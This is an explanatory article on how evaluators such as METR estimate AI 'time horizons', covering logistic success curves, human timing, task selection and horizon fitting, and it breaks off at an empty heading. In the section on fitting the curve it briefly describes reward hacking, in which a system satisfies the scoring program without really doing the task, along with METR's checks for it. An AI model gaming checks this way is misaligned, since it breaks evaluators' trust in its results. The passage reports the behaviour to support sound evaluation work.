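# Estimating which tasks AI systems can perform, across tasks of different difficulty and value

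## What is being estimated

Evaluators find out what an AI system can do by setting it tasks, such as programming jobs, research problems or office work, and recording which ones it completes. The result is usually the percentage of the test that the system got right. Estimating which tasks a system can perform means using that result to infer what it can do outside the test, such as how likely it is to complete a task of a certain difficulty, or how much of some body of work it could do. "System" means the AI together with the software that lets it act, such as tools for running code.

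The percentage alone is hard to interpret because it depends on the test as much as on the system. A system that completes 90% of quick tasks and 10% of long ones scores 62% on a test with 65 quick tasks and 35 long ones, but 38% on a test with 35 quick tasks and 65 long ones. A score of 62% could therefore come from a strong system on a hard test or a weak system on an easy one. Reading tests have the same problem. Stenner and Stone (2004), in *Does the Reader Comprehend the Text Because the Reader Is Able*, proposed treating comprehension as the difference between the reader's ability and the text's difficulty, which requires measuring both on one scale. Evaluators of AI systems have reached a similar answer, which takes a few definitions to state.

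### Success, difficulty and weight

An AI system may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, because its output is partly random. Each attempt is a run. The system's success probability on a task is the share of runs that would succeed if the evaluator could repeat the task indefinitely.

To make claims about tasks in general, the evaluator also has to specify the task mix, which is a population of tasks and the share of each kind of task in it. The bug reports a software company receives in a year are one task mix, and the contracts a lawyer receives are another. A test is a sample from some task mix, though its makers may not be able to say exactly which. For example, METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, conceded in a January 2026 note on the limits of its method that the population behind its tasks is not very well defined.

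Difficulty is whatever makes success less likely. The most common measure is human time, which is how long a qualified person takes to complete the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used tasks ranging from picking out the shell script among four file names (three seconds) to speeding up a program that tests trading strategies (eight hours). The AI system usually takes much less time than a person. Human time also differs from difficulty itself, since copying out a thousand addresses takes a person hours but a computer almost no time. Evaluators can instead infer each task's difficulty from which systems solve it, and they call the result latent difficulty.

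*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines a success curve as the average success probability, at each human time, over all the tasks in the mix that take a person that long. This average can hide large differences between tasks. The paper reanalyses METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. In 83% of system-task pairs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If a system's chances had depended on human time alone, the figure would have been about 60%. A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is therefore due in good part to a mix of tasks that the system nearly always completes and tasks that it nearly always fails, rather than to an even chance on each.

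Tasks can also differ in how much they matter. An evaluator expresses this with a weight for each task, which might stand for how often the task comes up, how many hours of work it represents or what someone pays for it. Leaving weights out amounts to giving every task the same weight. The test used by Kwa and colleagues contained families of similar tasks, and they gave each task in a larger family less weight so that a big family could not dominate the result.

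### Two systems and a hundred tasks

In an invented example, a test has 100 tasks: 70 take a person 15 minutes, 25 take 2 hours and 5 take 16 hours. Two systems, A and B, attempt them. For now, the success rates below are the systems' true rates, not estimates.

| Human time | Tasks | A: success | A: log-odds | B: success | B: log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 70 | 90% | 2.20 | 70% | 0.85 |
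| 2 hours | 25 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 16 hours | 5 | 10% | −2.20 | 30% | −0.85 |

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A success rate of 90% means odds of 0.9/0.1, or 9; a rate of 50% means odds of 1; and a rate of 10% means odds of 1/9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so for these three rates they are 2.20, 0 and −2.20. Statisticians like this scale because log-odds can take any value. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, so a sloping straight line through success rates will eventually predict a rate above 100% or below zero.

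The logistic function converts log-odds, written x, back into a probability:

success probability = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

where e is the constant 2.718. Log-odds of 0 give 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. The steps in x are equal, but the gains in probability shrink from 23 percentage points to 15 and then to 7. On a graph the function is an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends.

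Kwa and colleagues assumed that a system's log-odds fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises. With logarithms to base 2, so that one unit is one doubling of human time, their equation is:

log-odds of success = slope × (log₂ of the 50% horizon − log₂ of the human time)

The 50% horizon is the human time at which the system has an even chance of success. At that point, the bracket and the log-odds are both zero. Each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds by the slope. Human time doubles three times between 15 minutes and 2 hours, and three more times between 2 hours and 16 hours. System A's log-odds fall by 2.20 over each stretch, so its slope is 0.73 per doubling. System B's fall by 0.85, so its slope is 0.28. Both sets of invented figures fit the equation exactly, which real results never do. The equation also predicts success rates for human times not in the test,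 such as 32% for A and 43% for B on 4-hour tasks.

### A point on the curve or an average

Systems A and B both have a 50% horizon of 2 hours. A horizon is a single point on the success curve, and an evaluator can choose a different point. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists both a 50% and an 80% horizon for each system. A's 80% horizon is about 32 minutes, while B's is about 4 minutes. B's figure is shorter than any task in the test, so it comes entirely from the equation.

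The other way to summarise is to average success over a task mix. Multiply each task's success probability by its weight, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the weights:

weighted success rate = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

If every task has a weight of 1, system A scores (70 × 0.9 + 25 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.1) / 100 = 76%, and system B scores 63%. Weighting tasks by hours of work would put B ahead.

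The horizon is useful for finding out how hard a task a system can manage, or how quickly systems are improving. It is measured in ordinary units of time, and adding more easy tasks of the same kind to the test does not in principle change it. The average is useful to someone who has a particular workload to hand over and needs to know how much of it will get done. A and B have the same 2-hour horizon, so the horizon does not help a team choose between them. A team with a steady stream of 15-minute fixes should choose A, which fails at one in ten of them, while B fails at three in ten. A team with a few 16-hour problems and an easy way to check the answers should choose B, which solves three times as many of them as A.

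METR warns against delegating every task shorter than 2 hours to a system with a 2-hour horizon, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. The horizon also depends on the kind of task, though not on the share of long and short ones. When METR repeated its method in other fields, horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, while horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Finally, the definition requires success rates to fall as tasks take humans longer. On SWE-Lancer, a test made up of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a system's success. If price tracks working hours, as METR thinks it should, a horizon on those jobs would mean very little, but an average would still be meaningful because its definition does not require success to depend on difficulty.

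### Where the errors come from

Sampling error arises because the evaluator sees only some of the possible tasks and runs. In the example, with one run at each of the five 16-hour tasks and independent results, there is about a one-in-three chance that A does at least as well as B, although B's true success rate is three times A's. More runs help only up to a point, because the five tasks may themselves be unusual. Similar tasks also add less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a test of about 230 tasks that fall into only about 80 families. The resulting uncertainty can be very large. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

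Misspecification is error caused by assuming an equation of the wrong form. Suppose an evaluator assumes that A and B share one slope and fits the curves to all 100 tasks, counting each task equally. The best fit then gives A a horizon of about 3.4 hours and B one of about 1.2 hours, when both are really 2 hours. This happens because A and B perform differently on the many 15-minute tasks, and curves with a common slope can only reflect that difference through different horizons. This kind of error is dangerous because a million more tasks in the same proportions would produce the same wrong answer with a narrower confidence interval. It also occurs in real data. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks barely get harder for AI systems between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, while a straight line in log-odds has to keep falling through that range.

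Errors in the difficulty labels come from errors in the human times. If every task in the example took half as long as its label, both horizons would be 1 hour instead of 2, even though neither system performed any differently. Random errors mix easy tasks with hard ones, which makes the success curve flatter than it should be. Good labels are hard to get. For 29% of the 228 tasks that Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed, METR had no valid human timing and used an expert's figure instead. Even careful timings depend on who does the work. When Kwa and colleagues compared people on the same real software fixes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the programmers who maintained the code.

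### From school tests to AI systems

The Belgian mathematician Verhulst probably invented the logistic function in 1838 to describe population growth, according to *The early origins of the logit model* (2004). Educational testers adopted it in the late 1950s as part of item response theory, a body of statistical models that estimate people's ability and questions' difficulty together from right and wrong answers. *The Basics of Item Response Theory* (Baker, 2001) traces the theory to a 1943 paper by D. N. Lawley of the University of Edinburgh and gives F. M. Lord of the Educational Testing Service most of the credit for developing it. In the simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in the 1960s, the log-odds of a right answer equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. A question's difficulty is then the ability at which a person has an even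 chance of answering it correctly. Conversely, an AI system's 50% horizon is the task difficulty at which the system has an even chance of success.

Abilities on such a scale have no meaning outside it. A pupil with an ability of 1.3 is better than one with 0.8, but a teacher can't use either number to choose a book for them. The Lexile scale solved this for reading by tying ability to a property of texts. *Measuring Reading Comprehension with the Lexile Framework* (Stenner, 1996) describes an equation that predicts a text's difficulty from sentence length and word rarity, before anyone has read it. Stenner's group set the scale so that first reading books are at 200 and an encyclopedia is at 1200. A reader rated 1000 should answer 75% of questions correctly on a text rated 1000, so a Lexile rating is in effect a 75% horizon for reading.

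The group also checked the predicted difficulties against 1,780 questions from nine published reading tests. The average correlation was 0.84, or 0.93 after corrections for measurement error and for tests that covered only part of the range. But the equation failed on poetry, recipes, menus and shopping lists, so the group restricted the scale to continuous prose. An outside measure of difficulty, including human time, can work very well for one kind of material and fail on another.

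Kwa and colleagues measured AI systems much as Stenner had measured readers, but they rated difficulty by human time instead of sentence length and word rarity. Ngo had already proposed comparing AI systems with people in this way, and Carlsmith and Cotra had discussed similar ideas. Kwa and colleagues added the measurements by collecting 170 tasks, timing skilled people on most of them, and fitting a success curve to each system's results. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, released in 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Between those releases, the horizon of the leading systems doubled roughly every seven months.

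Those figures are now old, and the tasks have had to change with the systems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives METR's latest measurements and reports that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new test includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On one of the open-ended tasks, AI systems had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none of them useful.

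## Choosing the tasks and timing people on them

An evaluator can fit a success curve only to a system that passes some tasks and fails others. If every task is hard, weak systems all score zero, and their horizons could lie anywhere below the length of the shortest task. A test suite therefore needs tasks of very different lengths. Each task also needs a clear rule for success, and the tasks together should resemble work that people care about. These last two requirements often conflict, because a lot of valuable work has no simple test of success.

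### Building the suite

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 problems in programming, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems, each assigned a length of eight hours. The other 66 came from SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), single-step questions that take people 1 to 30 seconds. METR wrote SWAA because GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do none of the longer tasks. It wrote the questions without looking at any AI results, to avoid favouring or handicapping the systems. The suite still had few tasks between about 15 seconds and 4 minutes, which made horizons in that range hard to measure.

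In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in 79 families. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53. Most of the removals and revisions dealt with confusing instructions, errors in the scoring code, or tasks that a system could pass by a trick.

One of the shortest tasks, which takes a person a few seconds, is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password: credentials.txt, installation_notes.txt, main.py or launcher_win.exe. A medium task, which takes 56 minutes, is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks starts with a language model whose embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, have been scrambled. The goal is to recover as much of the model's performance as possible.

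A program scores every task. Where the score can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, METR sets a threshold and counts anything above it as a success. For HCAST tasks, the threshold is the target that the human participants also had to reach, and for RE-Bench it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. When Kwa and colleagues used the partial scores directly, the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out at nearly two hours instead of about one. They preferred the threshold because a model can average half marks on a task more easily than it can match a person in half of its attempts.

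The evaluator also has to decide what counts as one task. METR counts a piece of work as one task if it is coherent and can't be trivially split up. A thousand one-hour maths problems are therefore a one-hour task done a thousand times, but debugging a complex system can be a single task of many hours if each fix exposes the next fault.

### Timing people

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. For the original suite, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. Participants worked on HCAST tasks in the same computing environment as the AI systems. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others.

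The participants have the written instructions and their general expertise, but none of the knowledge that an employee picks up about a particular project, such as where past bugs have come from. The researchers watched 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

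The very short and very long tasks needed different procedures. Starting and stopping the usual recording adds seconds or tens of seconds, which is too much error for a two-second question, so METR staff answered the SWAA questions on a web page built to time only how long they took to read the question and choose an answer. On RE-Bench, people had a fixed eight hours to score as highly as they could. The eight-hour length of those tasks is therefore a limit that METR chose, and the human results determine only the pass mark.

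People's times on the same task vary a lot, and METR combines them with the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n times. Suppose three people finish one of the 2-hour tasks in the worked example in 1, 2 and 4 hours. The product is 8 and its cube root is 2, so the human time is 2 hours. The arithmetic mean is 2 hours 20 minutes. If the slowest person had taken 16 hours instead of 4, the arithmetic mean would have risen to 6 hours 20 minutes, but the geometric mean only to 3 hours 10 minutes.

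The geometric mean is an ordinary average taken on the logarithmic scale, the same scale the success curve uses for difficulty. It suits completion times because they tend to vary by ratios, so taking twice as long as usual is about as common as taking half as long. Kwa and colleagues also found that it predicted AI success better than the arithmetic mean. According to METR, switching to the arithmetic mean would raise the task times by about 25%.

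### Failed attempts and unfinished tasks

Of the 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded. METR leaves out the failures when it calculates human times. METR researcher David Rein explained in an AXRP podcast interview, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that people fail for many reasons unrelated to difficulty. They may never have used a tool that the task depends on, they may get bored, or they may give up early to move on to a task where they are more likely to earn a bonus.

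But a failed attempt still shows that the task would have taken that person longer than the time they spent. If a fourth person gave up on the invented task after 6 hours, counting the attempt as exactly 6 hours would give a geometric mean of about 2 hours 38 minutes, and the true figure would be higher. Medical statisticians use a method called survival analysis to deal with a similar problem, patients who leave a trial. Rein thought METR would need more attempts per task to use this method well. *Time Horizon 1.1* tasks typically have about four attempts each.

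Leaving out failed attempts makes human times too short, especially on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the participants succeed. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes this point and concludes that the published horizons are too low. The time limit adds to the problem. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* observes that METR mostly cut people off at eight hours. A task that takes people anywhere from 1 to 10 hours would get about the same rating as one that takes 1 to 100 hours, because only people who finish within the limit count.

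When METR has no valid timings for a task, it estimates the human time from similar tasks and from trial runs that did not follow the full timing rules. These estimates can be unreliable. For example, nobody completed the contributor's own task in a formal timing, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had recruited, and both of them earned more if the reported time was longer. METR's data listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

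The contributor then refitted METR's trend without the tasks whose times were estimated, and the trend barely changed. One likely reason is that AI systems always failed most of those tasks, so it made little difference whether a task was labeled 10 hours or 18. The labels will matter more once systems begin to pass long tasks. In the current suite, METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

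### Whose time counts

The time a task takes people depends on whom the evaluator hires. METR acknowledges that top engineers would be faster than its participants, so timing them would shorten every measured task time and every time horizon. Participants also need some skill in the relevant field, since times from randomly chosen people would not reflect how long the work takes those who normally do it.

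Familiarity with the code can matter even more. In the comparison on METR's own software, a maintainer fixed a missing-folder error in 5 minutes, while an outside contractor took 81. Kwa and colleagues found that the contractors' times predicted AI results better than the maintainers' did. For instance, adding simple comments to ten files took the maintainers less than five minutes and a contractor about an hour and a half. AI systems failed at this task in all of about 30 runs. METR therefore advises readers to think of a 2-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in 2 hours.

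The critic Nathan Witkin regards these gaps as proof that the human times are inflated. He points out in *Against the METR graph* that a task that takes METR's participants five hours might take an engineer with the right background one hour. Calling it a five-hour task would then exaggerate how much of that engineer's work an AI system could replace. This is a good argument against reading the horizon as hours of an experienced employee's time, but it does not make the timings wrong as a measure of how long newcomers take.

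Witkin also objects to the sample and the pay. METR found most of its participants through its employees' professional contacts, and Witkin estimates that it used about three successful timings per task. Participants earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, so slow work could pay better than fast work. Only the fastest person on each task received the speed bonus. But the success bonus could also encourage people to abandon hard tasks, which would shorten the recorded times by removing slow attempts. Timings under another pay scheme would be needed to tell which effect is larger.

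### Are the tasks realistic?

Kwa and colleagues listed several differences between their tasks and ordinary work. A program scores the tasks, which rules out work whose quality is a matter of judgement. The tasks don't require cooperating or competing with anyone. Resources are rarely scarce, a single mistake rarely ruins an attempt, and the environment doesn't change unless the system changes it. In January 2026, Witkin used this list to argue that results on such tasks are almost no evidence of whether AI could replace knowledge workers.

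METR had two contractors and a researcher check the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 "messiness" factors, such as novel situations, irreversible mistakes and the need to seek out information. The average task had 3.2 factors and none had more than 8, while writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each additional factor was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length would predict.

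On the messier half of the tasks, no system succeeded more than 30% of the time, and Witkin argues that METR should have made this its headline result. The score is low partly because the messier tasks also tend to take people longer. METR's main reply is that, among tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. The comparison doesn't show whether the same is true of work like the research paper, which is messier than anything in the suite.

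The messiness ratings are debatable. Rein told AXRP that one colleague would call none of the tasks messy, since they all state what to do and have a scoring program. Changes that make a task messier for people can also make it easier for an AI system. METR took a task about finding a fact in a folder of documents, gave the files meaningless names and stopped naming the report that held the answer. The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for exactly those words, missed a file called "ARA report" and guessed. With no name to search for, it searched the documents more broadly.

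Of these differences, automatic scoring has the clearest evidence against it. SWE-bench Verified tests AI systems on real problems from open-source software, and a fix passes if it gets through the project's automatic checks. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that the projects' maintainers would reject about half of the passing fixes from recent AI systems. Developers can also use almost any automatically scored task to train their systems, so the systems get far more practice at this kind of work than at work that needs a human judge.

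Witkin also worries that systems may have seen the answers, since about a third of the HCAST tasks in the original suite have published solutions. When the HCAST task contributor kept only the private HCAST tasks and the SWAA questions, systems that can do month-long tasks were predicted to arrive about half a year later. This is only weakly reassuring, because just 32 of the original tasks were private HCAST tasks.

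### Tasks that systems can almost do

Test makers have little use for tasks that every system passes or that none will pass for years. METR says it mostly writes tasks that systems can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. This saves money, but it can bias the result even if the human time for every task is measured correctly, because tasks that take people the same time differ in how hard they are for AI.

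Suppose the evaluator in the worked example had drafted forty 2-hour tasks, of which system A always solves 20 and always fails 20, so its true success rate is 50%. If the evaluator drops 10 of the solved tasks as too easy, A's rate on the remaining 30 falls to 33%. If the log-odds of success shifted by the same amount at every task length, A's horizon would fall from 2 hours to about 1. If the evaluator drops 10 of the failed tasks as hopeless instead, A's rate rises to 67% and, with the same assumption, its horizon rises to nearly 4 hours. A test maker who looks for tasks just out of a system's reach drops some tasks of both kinds, and the two errors may not cancel out.

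The first kind of filtering is common. HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, two well-known question sets, deliberately excluded questions that the best language models of the day could answer. HCAST aimed for realistic tasks instead of the hardest possible ones, which should make the bias smaller.

The choice of tasks affects the results. When METR moved to the 228-task suite, its time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Its estimate of how long the horizon has taken to double since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of updating the suite without rigid selection criteria. If evaluators wrote down and fixed their criteria before running any system, other people could at least see which tasks they left out.

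The current suite also has an upper limit of 16 hours, above which METR considers measurements unreliable. Newer tests such as MirrorCode, described in METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), include programs that would take people weeks to recreate.

### Other ways to label difficulty

Timing people is slow and expensive. METR's researchers estimate that they spent more than $150,000 on human timings for the original suite. The resulting label works fairly well, since the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success between tasks. Several cheaper labels exist.

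The simplest method is to ask experts how long a task would take. It requires only people who know the field, and it is often the only practical option for tests that somebody else built. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared tests from many fields, and some of its task lengths came from timing people while others came only from estimates. But experts can be badly wrong about particular tasks. METR timed contractors on four SWE-bench Verified problems that annotators had labelled as fixes of under 15 minutes, and the contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Part of the gap again comes from familiarity, because the annotators had imagined an engineer who already knew the code a little. On two problems labelled 1 to 4 hours, the contractors took between 2 and 3 hours, which is within the estimate.

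An evaluator could also measure a task's difficulty by the share of people who succeed at it. This requires a well-defined group of people and many attempts, and it mostly measures how rare the required knowledge is. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein for AXRP, compared multiplying 67 by 34 by hand with solving a simple differential equation. Far fewer people can solve the equation, but those who can may need about the same time for both. Rein said that METR deliberately leaves expertise out, because AI systems can answer doctoral-level science questions and still struggle with longer everyday jobs.

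A task's price reflects both the time and the expertise it takes, but it is only available when people buy the task separately. Price is a poor measure of difficulty when machines can easily do work that requires expensive human skills. In the 1940s, multiplying ten-digit numbers was skilled paid work, so a forecaster who judged difficulty by price would have expected machines to take a long time to learn it. On SWE-Lancer, price was not linked to AI systems' success, which suggests that the measure has the same weakness for present-day systems.

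Counting the steps in a task comes closest to what Rein would like to measure. If every step carried a 1% risk of a fatal error, a system would complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time, and difficulty could be calculated from the number of steps. But steps are hard to define, since one person may write in a single command what another writes in ten. METR tried counting actions and learned little that was useful, and Rein expected it to keep using the time people take, adjusted for other features of the task.

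## Fitting a success curve and reading a horizon from it

Once an evaluator has a set of tasks and their human times, the rest of the standard method is a short calculation. Kwa and colleagues introduced it, and METR used it with small changes for its Time Horizon 1.1 results:

1. Run the system several times on every task and record its success rate on each. Six to eight runs per task are typical.
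2. Take the logarithm of each task's human time.
3. Give each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family.
4. Find the curve, described by a 50% horizon and a slope, that makes the recorded results most probable.
5. Solve the equation of that curve for the human time at which success is 50%, 80% or any other level.

Running the tasks takes far longer than fitting the curve. METR allows at least one to two weeks for testing a system, partly because some successes are false. A system may satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and several people review those runs before the results go into the fit.

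### The curve and the likelihood

With natural logarithms (ln) instead of base 2, and with h for the 50% horizon and t for the human time in the same units, the equation of the curve is:

log-odds of success = slope × (ln h − ln t)

The natural logarithm rises by 0.693 each time t doubles, so system A's slope of 0.73 per doubling becomes 0.73/0.693, or about 1.06, and system B's 0.28 becomes 0.41. The curves do not change. METR uses natural logarithms and Nguyen and Fithian use base 2, so anyone comparing their slopes has to convert one set first.

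The same equation is easier to use in terms of odds:

odds of success = (h / t)^slope

Doubling a task's length halves the odds of success if the slope is 1, but if the slope is 0.5, the length has to quadruple to halve them.

To find the best curve, the evaluator needs a score for how well each candidate matches the results. Suppose a system solved a task in 6 of 8 runs. If a curve gives it a success probability of p at that human time, the chance of such a record is proportional to p⁶(1 − p)², which is largest when p is 0.75, the rate the system achieved. Taking the logarithm and dividing by the 8 runs gives 0.75 ln p + 0.25 ln(1 − p). Adding up the same expression for every task, with S for the observed success rate and w for the task's weight, gives the score:

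log-likelihood = sum of w × [S × ln p + (1 − S) × ln(1 − p)]

A computer adjusts h and the slope until no change raises the total. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood.

In the worked example, suppose that system A's observed success rates equal its true ones and that every task has a weight of 1. A curve with a 2-hour horizon and a slope of 1.06 scores −41.7. Changing only the horizon, to 4 hours, lowers the score to −44.9. Changing only the slope, to system B's, lowers it from −41.7 to −50.4. No curve can score above −41.7, because the first curve passes exactly through all three success rates.

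Because of the logarithm, a failure lowers the total much more when the curve gives a high chance of success. A failure on a task with a 50% chance of success adds −0.69, but a failure on a task with a 99.9% chance adds −6.9, ten times as much. AI systems occasionally fail at very easy tasks, as METR has found, and a few such failures can flatten the whole curve.

### Family weights and other choices in the fit

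A family of n tasks, each with a weight of 1/√n, has a total weight of √n. If 16 of the 2-hour tasks in the example were variants of one problem, together they would count as 4 tasks, a compromise between 16 unrelated tasks and one task repeated 16 times. The largest families in METR's suite have 20 tasks and count as about 4.5. Dropping the weights changes METR's horizons by less than 10%.

Without weights, the calculation is exactly maximum likelihood under the assumption that runs are independent given the human time. Nguyen and Fithian call that assumption "certainly wrong", since two runs at the same task usually end the same way. They add that the success curve may still be right. The average success rate at each human time can follow the curve even when runs at the same task are correlated, but the correlation makes the estimate less certain than it would be with the same number of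 independent runs.

Each system gets its own fit, so its horizon doesn't change when another system is tested. In item response theory, testing another system usually can change the existing estimates, because the question difficulties are estimated from all the systems' answers. The common two-parameter form also gives each question its own slope. Kwa and colleagues instead gave each system a slope, which requires fewer parameters when there are many more tasks than systems. They ignored lucky guesses. A system has a 25% chance of guessing the answer to some of the shortest questions, but they found that this mattered only for GPT-2 and GPT-3.

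Small details of the fit can matter for the strongest systems. Until March 2026, METR's software used regularization, applying a penalty based on the square of the slope, which made every curve slightly too flat. A flatter curve must also match a system's overall success rate on the test. For a strong system that rate is well above 50%, so the flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer human time. When METR removed the penalty, the 50% horizons of recent systems fell by up to 20%. The 50% horizons of weak systems had mostly been too short, as had 80% horizons generally.

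### Horizons at other success levels

To find the horizon for a success level p, set the odds p/(1 − p) equal to (h / t)^slope and solve for t:

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/slope)

When p is 80%, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so System A's 80% horizon is 120 minutes × (1/4)^(1/1.06), or about 32 minutes. System B's is 120 minutes × (1/4)^(1/0.41), or about 4 minutes. B's success rate falls so gradually with task length that it is above 80% only for very short tasks.

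A more realistic system has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6. On one-hour tasks, its odds of success are 12^0.6, or 4.4, so it succeeds on 82% of them. On 48-hour tasks, the odds are (1/4)^0.6, or 0.44, so it succeeds on 30%. Its 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours, a tenth of its 50% horizon.

| Success level | System A | System B | 12-hour system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.4 hours | 60 hours | 121 hours |
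| 50% | 2 hours | 2 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 32 minutes | 4 minutes | 1.2 hours |
| 90% | 15 minutes | 33 seconds | 18 minutes |
| 98% | 3 minutes | 0.5 seconds | 66 seconds |

These figures for the 12-hour system are close to METR's March 2026 estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which were 11 hours 59 minutes at 50% and about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%. The 50% estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so a prediction for 48-hour tasks relies entirely on the equation.

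The slope can be calculated from a system's published 50% and 80% horizons by dividing ln 4 by the natural logarithm of their ratio. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, quoted METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. METR obtained these figures before it removed the penalty. Their ratio is about 5.5, so the slope is about 0.8, which implies a success rate of roughly 27% on 8-hour tasks. In the original study, Kwa and colleagues found that most systems had 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1.

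The second parameter allows this ratio to vary. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the same curve to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and compares it with a one-parameter rule in which success decays exponentially with human time. Under that rule, every system's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, so systems A and B could not differ in this ratio.

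### Why evaluators report the 50% horizon

At 50%, the term 1/p − 1 equals 1, so the slope doesn't affect the horizon. At any other level, an error in the slope changes the horizon. If the slope of the 12-hour system were 0.5 instead of 0.6, its 80% horizon would be 45 minutes and its 99% horizon about 4 seconds. If the slope were 0.7, its 80% horizon would be 1 hour 39 minutes and its 99% horizon about a minute.

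In a logistic fit, a run provides the most information about the position of the curve when success and failure are equally likely. The information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. This product is 0.25 at 50%, 0.16 at 80% and about 0.01 at 99%, so about 25 runs at 99% provide as much information as one at 50%.

Measuring horizons at high success levels also requires nearly perfect tasks. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no system could score above 98%, and every system's 99% horizon would be measured as zero. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes it hard to design them and to time people doing them.

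Evaluators can therefore measure the 50% level best, although many users need more reliability. METR describes its 80% horizon as something of an afterthought, included to check that the trend did not depend on the choice of 50%. In the original study, the two horizons grew at almost the same rate, so the trend did not depend on that choice.

### How hard tasks affect the 80% horizon

The 20%, 50% and 80% horizons all come from the same two numbers, so results on hard tasks affect the 80% horizon even though it describes how a system does on easier ones. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so if the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon, the 20% horizon has to be ten times the 50% horizon.

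This can make an improved system look less reliable. Suppose the test had 30 tasks of each length instead of 70, 25 and 5, and a new version of system A solved 40% of the 16-hour tasks instead of 10%, with no change on the others. The 50% horizon of the best-fitting curve would rise from 2 hours to about 4.9. But the curve's slope would fall from 1.06 to 0.56, and its 80% horizon would drop from 32 minutes to 24. The curve would predict 84% success on 15-minute tasks, although the system still solved 90% of them.

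The result depends on which tasks the test contains. With the original 70, 25 and 5 tasks, the same improvement would leave the 80% horizon at about 33 minutes, because the many short tasks keep that end of the curve from moving. The 50% horizon would rise only to 3 hours.

An improvement on easy tasks can lower the 50% horizon. METR edited Claude Opus 4.6's results to turn every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. This made the best-fitting curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and nearly doubled the 80% horizon to over 2 hours.

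Someone who wants to know how reliably a system does short tasks should therefore look at its success rate on those tasks before its 80% horizon. METR recommends a more flexible curve to anyone whose test is large enough to fit one, but says its own test has too few tasks to estimate more than a couple of extra parameters.

### Common misreadings of a horizon

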